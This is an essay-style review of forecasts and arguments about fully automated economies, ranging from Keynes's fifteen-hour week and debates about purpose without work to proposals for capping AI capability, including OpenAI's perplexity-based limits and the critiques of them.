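Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the American economy up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The economy grows 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of the people in cognitive occupations are unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit a scenario between these two, in which GDP rises by 8 percent and cognitive employment falls by 4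 percent by 2030.

Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ so much. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), the main reason is that AI researchers expect AGI and most economists don't. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that economists' own long-run forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

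Expectations about AI itself seem to matter more when insiders are compared with the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

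In an October 2026 Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 54 percent expected AI to bring significant growth to many or nearly all of the G20 economies within ten years, and most didn't expect lasting mass unemployment. But the G20 leaves out nearly all of the world's poorest countries, which have the most to lose if catch-up growth ends.

Economists are more cautious about paying people who don't work. ABC News reported in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) that hundreds of them signed an open letter in July 2026 saying that institutions must act now on AI's economic effects. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, while only 37 percent supported paying every American adult $1,000 a month, which 48 percent of the public supported.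 Some respondents thought such payments would become inevitable if AI advanced rapidly. The median economist gave the United States a less than 1 percent chance of adopting them by the end of 2026.

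## What a fully automated society would aim at

Even if everyone had an income once machines did the work, people would still have to decide how to spend their days and what the machines should be for. The economist John Maynard Keynes took up both questions at the start of the Great Depression, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that by 2030 the standard of living in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and that people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. If they avoided major wars and a large rise in population, he thought, they would have solved "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence that had occupied every earlier generation.

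Keynes's income forecast was about right, even though a world war began nine years after he made it and the world's population has since quadrupled. In *Presentation for the Miami Book Fair*, his biographer Skidelsky (2024) reports that average real income in rich countries has risen about fivefold since 1930, from $5,000 to $25,000 in 1990 dollars. The full-time week, however, has shrunk only from about 50 hours to 40. If income fell in line with hours, someone who worked 15 hours a week today would get about $9,400, nearly twice the 1930 average. People in rich countries could therefore have adopted Keynes's short week and still lived much better than people did in 1930.

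Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality. Hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and since then the well-off have taken most of the gains from higher productivity. That may explain why a cleaner can't afford to work less, but it doesn't explain why a well-paid lawyer keeps working as much. Few employers offer lawyers a 15-hour week. Weekly figures also miss some of the leisure people gained by starting work later in life and spending more years retired. Business leaders still predict a shorter week. Fortune (2026) reports that in April OpenAI proposed a four-day week without a pay cut, and that JPMorgan Chase's chief, Jamie Dimon, expects a week of three and a half days. With eight-hour days, either would be about twice as long as the 15-hour week Keynes expected.

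### Whether wants ever stop rising

People may also have kept working because they kept wanting more. Keynes divided needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs, such as the need for the biggest house in the street, only because meeting them would put them above other people.

Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, meaning they would prefer to put further effort into something other than getting richer. This is a usable stopping rule because we can observe whether people turn down overtime to do other things. Relative needs, such as having the biggest house, have no such stopping point because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they", he wrote. Machines could double the size of every house without changing whose was the biggest.

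The division is less clear than Keynes hoped, because inventions create new absolute needs. A patient with failing kidneys wants a transplant whether or not her neighbours have had one, but none was available in 1930, because surgeons first transplanted a kidney successfully in 1954. Trammell's imaginary Mongolian, who could foresee only more yogurt, yurts and horses, would not have foreseen this kind of need or the frivolous ones.

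People can stay better off for a long time after getting what they want. In 2020 the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini reported that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later. But the winners had become richer than their neighbours as well as richer than before, so the result doesn't show which of Keynes's two classes of needs the money satisfied. Full automation, unlike a lottery, might make everyone richer at once.

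People would probably want more no matter how much a society produced, but that doesn't mean the society must keep building machines until they want nothing more. More output can cure diseases, but it can't satisfy a wish to be ahead of other people, so a society that wanted to stop at some point could reasonably start by ignoring that wish.

### The argument that life would lack purpose

Keynes worried more about what people would do once they had enough. He wrote that mankind would lose "its traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown. He quoted the epitaph of an old charwoman who looked forward to doing nothing for ever while others in heaven did the singing. He thought life would be tolerable only for the people who sang, and that few people could sing. The idle rich of his day did not encourage him, because he thought most of them had failed at leisure.

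His worry belongs to an argument that people still make about automation:

1. A good life needs a purpose.
2. An activity gives a person purpose only if something worthwhile depends on her doing it.
3. Once machines can do everything at least as well as people, nothing worthwhile depends on what any person does.
4. So nobody in a fully automated society could have a good life.

Keynes himself doubted the first premise. He mocked the "purposive" man who loves his cat's kittens more than his cat, and the kittens' kittens more than the kittens, and so never enjoys any of them. He thought people admired this habit because it helped them accumulate capital, and that they could drop it once they had enough. He thought most people would still need a little work to be content, but that three hours a day would be enough.

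The political theorist Hannah Arendt was gloomier, warning in *The Human Condition* (1958) of "a society of laborers without labor" and saying nothing could be worse. She distinguished three kinds of activity. Labour keeps people alive and has to be repeated daily, like cooking dinner. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and cathedrals, and action is what people do and say together as citizens. Arendt thought modern society had come to prize labour and forgotten why the other two mattered, so automation would free people for activities they no longer knew how to value. But this is a fear about habits, and people can learn new ones. A machine also can't be a citizen on someone else's behalf, so in Arendt's own scheme people would still have at least action to take part in.

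Studies of unemployed people offer some evidence about life without work. In the early 1930s, the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read but borrowed only about half as many library books as before. They were also poor and ashamed, and shame may account for much of the decline. In 2014, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb reported that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although their days hardly changed. They were simply no longer expected to have a job. If nobody were expected to work, that part of the misery of unemployment might disappear. But pensioners can look back on decades of work, so their contentment is weak evidence about people who never work.

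In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should be glad to lose their jobs, because most jobs put them under somebody else's control and take up too much of their lives, and workers have little power to fix this on their own. He is much less happy about machines taking over science and the fight against disease, because this work gives people a purpose even when it is unpaid. He considers whether people should merge with machines to keep up, but he prefers a life of games and other pursuits whose results matter mainly to the people who take part.

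Danaher's complaints about jobs are fair, but most of them are equally good reasons to improve jobs. People who lose their jobs are still under somebody else's control if they have to live on payments from the owners of the machines.

Bernard Suits had already defended a life of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he described playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she wants to get it in by hitting it with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would be no help. She has something to strive for even though nobody needs the result, which is a good reason to reject the second premise. In Suits's Utopia, machines provide every good and there is nothing left to discover, so people who miss carpentry or science take them up as games.

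Suits himself raised the main difficulty. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper fears that people would decide a life of mere games wasn't worth living, and would persuade themselves that somebody needed their houses and discoveries after all. The popularity of chess since Deep Blue partly answers this, because it shows that people will keep playing a game that machines play better. But those players also have jobs and families, so it doesn't show that games would be enough for a whole life.

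*Deep Utopia* (2024), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, extends the problem to leisure. Someone who loses her job could run to stay fit, learn Italian or spend more time with her children, but technology might remove many of her reasons for doing these things herself. A pill might keep her fit, a machine might put Italian straight into her head, and a robot might settle the baby faster than she could. Technology might even give her the pleasure of golf without her playing. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". He doesn't conclude that life would be empty, since people would still have pleasure, rich experiences, activities they enjoy for their own sake, and ties of custom and affection. They could also set purposes for themselves and one another.

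Those ties are the best reason to reject the third premise. If a woman promised her dying mother that she would look after the grave, a robot might keep it tidier but couldn't fulfill the promise for her. A child who wants his father at the school play wants him there even if someone else would watch more attentively. However good machines became, some worthwhile things would still depend on a particular person, because they only count if that person does them.

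This leaves people with less than they have now, because no person would provide for a family or find a cure, and some would feel that loss badly. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replies that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. That is true of amateur pianists but less comforting to an average doctor. Her patients need her because the better doctors are busy, whereas a company could run a copy of a machine doctor for every patient. Still, losing one kind of purpose is much milder than the argument's conclusion that nobody could have a good life.

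### What workers want to hand over

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations which of their current tasks they would like AI agents to automate. The workers, surveyed between January and May 2025, favoured automating about 46 percent of the tasks they rated, particularly the repetitive and low-value ones. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work, so they mostly wanted to improve their jobs rather than stop working.

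Shao and colleagues also had workers rate tasks on a five-level Human Agency Scale, which runs from the agent doing the task alone to the agent needing continual human involvement. In most occupations, workers most often chose a level near the middle, close to an equal partnership.

These workers' wages depended on the tasks they were rating, so some may have been protecting their pay. A 2013 Gallup poll removed that concern by asking working Americans what they would do if they won $10 million in a lottery, and about two thirds said they would keep working. But they were imagining a world in which their friends still had to work, and they might answer differently if nobody did. Preferences could also change as agents improve, just as experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do.

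### Abundance, cures and open options

AI companies usually describe the purpose of automation as curing diseases and making everyone rich. Amodei suggests that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, preventing or treating nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan. Barnett and colleagues add mind uploading, travel close to the speed of light and very pleasant drugs with no major side effects, and suggest that people may "become gods".

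A cure makes a good endpoint because doctors can tell when they have reached it, as they did when smallpox disappeared in the 1970s. Abundance is much vaguer. It could mean meeting everyone's absolute needs as they stand today, which a society could do and know it had done. It could also mean giving people whatever they want, which is impossible because not everyone can satisfy what Keynes called relative needs, the desire to be better off than others.

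OpenAI now describes its purpose in narrower terms. In a 2026 note quoted in the title of TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reject total automation as a goal. The Decoder reports that they want advanced AI to be "abundant, affordable, safe, useful" and easy enough for everyone to benefit from it. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could build such a system and hope that people kept working anyway, but its customers, who aren't bound by the note, would decide whether to keep their staff.

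In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that nobody yet knows enough to choose a final destination for society. Most of the utopias that past generations confidently imagined now look dreadful. He also rejects "protopianism", the policy of fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, because it can't settle which of several huge problems should come first. He proposes aiming for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Society could aim for this without knowing where it will end up, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see the value of a good education.

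MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. The society would also need to keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn the arrangement.

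These goods can conflict. MacAskill's example of a question that protopianism can't answer is whether to speed AI up to get cures sooner or slow it down for safety. His list, which he calls provisional, includes goods that support each choice and doesn't rank them. The advice to keep options open favours caution, since a catastrophe would permanently close nearly all of them, while a cure could still arrive ten years later. But the delay would also take away the options of everyone who died of the disease in those ten years.

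A viatopia also has no obvious end, though a society in one would eventually have to choose a future or decide not to. One reader of the Forethought newsletter suggested that society should never settle on a final answer, even after aeons. That would keep it from locking in a mistake, but some people would never get the future they wanted because somebody else might want a different one later.

### Stopping short of superintelligence

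Other people would rather limit what AI developers may build than choose an aim for a fully automated society. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among hundreds of public figures who called for a ban on developing superintelligence in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank whose president is Max Tegmark, organised the statement and has since counted about 134,000 signatures. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it.

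The statement comes closer to a stopping rule than most proposals do, because it specifies what would end the ban. But it doesn't define "broad" agreement or "strong" support, or specify who would judge them. It also largely fails to address full automation. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A machine that did every job only as well as an average worker, but for a tenth of the pay, would not meet that definition and could still put nearly everyone out of work. Some supporters object to that prospect too. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains of companies racing to build AI that is "designed to replace people".

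Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent wanted robust regulation, and only 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark claimed that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but this overstates the result, since the other 95 percent includes people who are unsure or want only slightly more regulation. Other polling that the Future of Life Institute has publicised found that nearly 70 percent of voters, including 70 percent of Republicans, thought oversight of AI companies was very or extremely important. The institute campaigns for regulation, so it has good reason to publicise such polls, but that doesn't easily explain the large majorities on both questions.

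Some of the people building AI also want help slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that these workers asked the US government in July 2026 to help create a plan for a slowdown. This is evidence of worry inside the companies, though the signers were self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues.

### Whether anyone has a choice

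All these proposals assume that people can decide where automation goes. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) deny this in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor despite any barriers people put in its way.

They offer two kinds of evidence. Inventors often make the same discovery independently at almost the same time. In 1886 an American and a Frenchman each found the process that factories still use to make aluminium, and in 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day. Civilisations that had no contact with each other have also developed similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a standing army, much as the Spanish did.

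Barnett and colleagues argue from this that nobody can hold back a technology that brings a quick and overwhelming advantage. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but several built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute. They think labour-saving AI is like the weapons, because tools that still need a person are no substitute for it. Someone has to push a vacuum cleaner, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Companies that insisted on keeping human workers would lose out to those that didn't.

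Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on toys, but didn't use it for transport. Historians often attribute this to a lack of draft animals, but Drago points out that a handcart doesn't need one. His better objection is that Barnett and colleagues can explain away any counterexample. If people give up a technology, it can't have offered a decisive advantage, and if they haven't given it up, that confirms the theory. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning this way, arguing that a cloning programme would take decades to produce benefits and that only one generation has passed since it became feasible. They could make their claim testable by listing in advance which technologies nobody will be able to resist.

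The history of nuclear weapons also supports Drago more than it seems to. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. Treaties and pressure seem to have kept the number well below that, though they didn't eliminate the weapons. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that humanity's ability to act together isn't fixed, and that a civilisation better at it could choose its own path through the available technologies. This is true, but it doesn't much help people who have to coordinate this decade.

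Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, regard disputes like this one as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, more than about AI itself. That description fits the exchange over the Aztecs quite well. But the two sides also have a practical disagreement, because Barnett and colleagues concede that regulation can delay a technology. If citizens need to acquire shares in the machines while their government still depends on their taxes, a ten-year delay could decide who owns everything afterwards.

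Even if full automation were inevitable, that wouldn't make it a purpose. A stream ends up on the valley floor, but reaching it isn't the stream's purpose. Aristotle made the same point about death, which ends a life but isn't what the life is for. Barnett and colleagues argue separately that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring longer lives, an end to chronic pain and a greater capacity for joy, and they think these benefits would far outweigh the costs. That argument needs its own support, because evidence such as Aztec street grids has little bearing on whether automation would be good.

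### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders evidently think companies have some choice. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

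For a yardstick they suggest perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one fragment at a time and gives a probability to every fragment that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually did, then

loss = average of −log(p)

perplexity = e^loss

so a lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of AI's many techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. If so, a single number could track the thing that matters most.

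OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began to solve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the typical probability that a model gave to the right next fragment of code rose from 37 to 47 percent between those two losses. Under a limit, no company would let its models' loss fall below a set figure until it could monitor them well enough.

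Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that by OpenAI's own figures, perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress in those years came after the first stage, so a limit on perplexity would have missed it.

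Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he doesn't think loss alone is a good enough basis for a limit. According to The Rupture Brief, his figures give OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. He expects companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if the first stage were limited, and he thinks that may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 could mean quite different things at OpenAI and at a rival.

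A more basic problem with using perplexity to limit AI "relative to people" is that machines overtook people by this measure years ago, when they could still do very little of people's work. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next fragment of ordinary text than even small language models of the time. A government that had promised to halt training at human level would already have passed that point. The limit would have to refer to what models can do at a given perplexity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

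Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls "evolving limits" a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a limit that moves only when a company meets a stated condition is still a limit, and the Future of Life Institute's ban would also end once its conditions were met. But Altman and Brockman haven't stated a condition that anyone could apply. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

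Pachocki has since told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". Kaplan's suggestion of placing outside evaluators inside the companies would help, because a company that sets its own limit and takes its own measurements is in the position OpenAI held under its first AGI clause with Microsoft. The evaluators could use loss as an early warning, since a company knows it before the second stage of training begins. They could then test the finished model's capabilities before deciding whether the company may go on, but they would need to write down the passing score before seeing the results.
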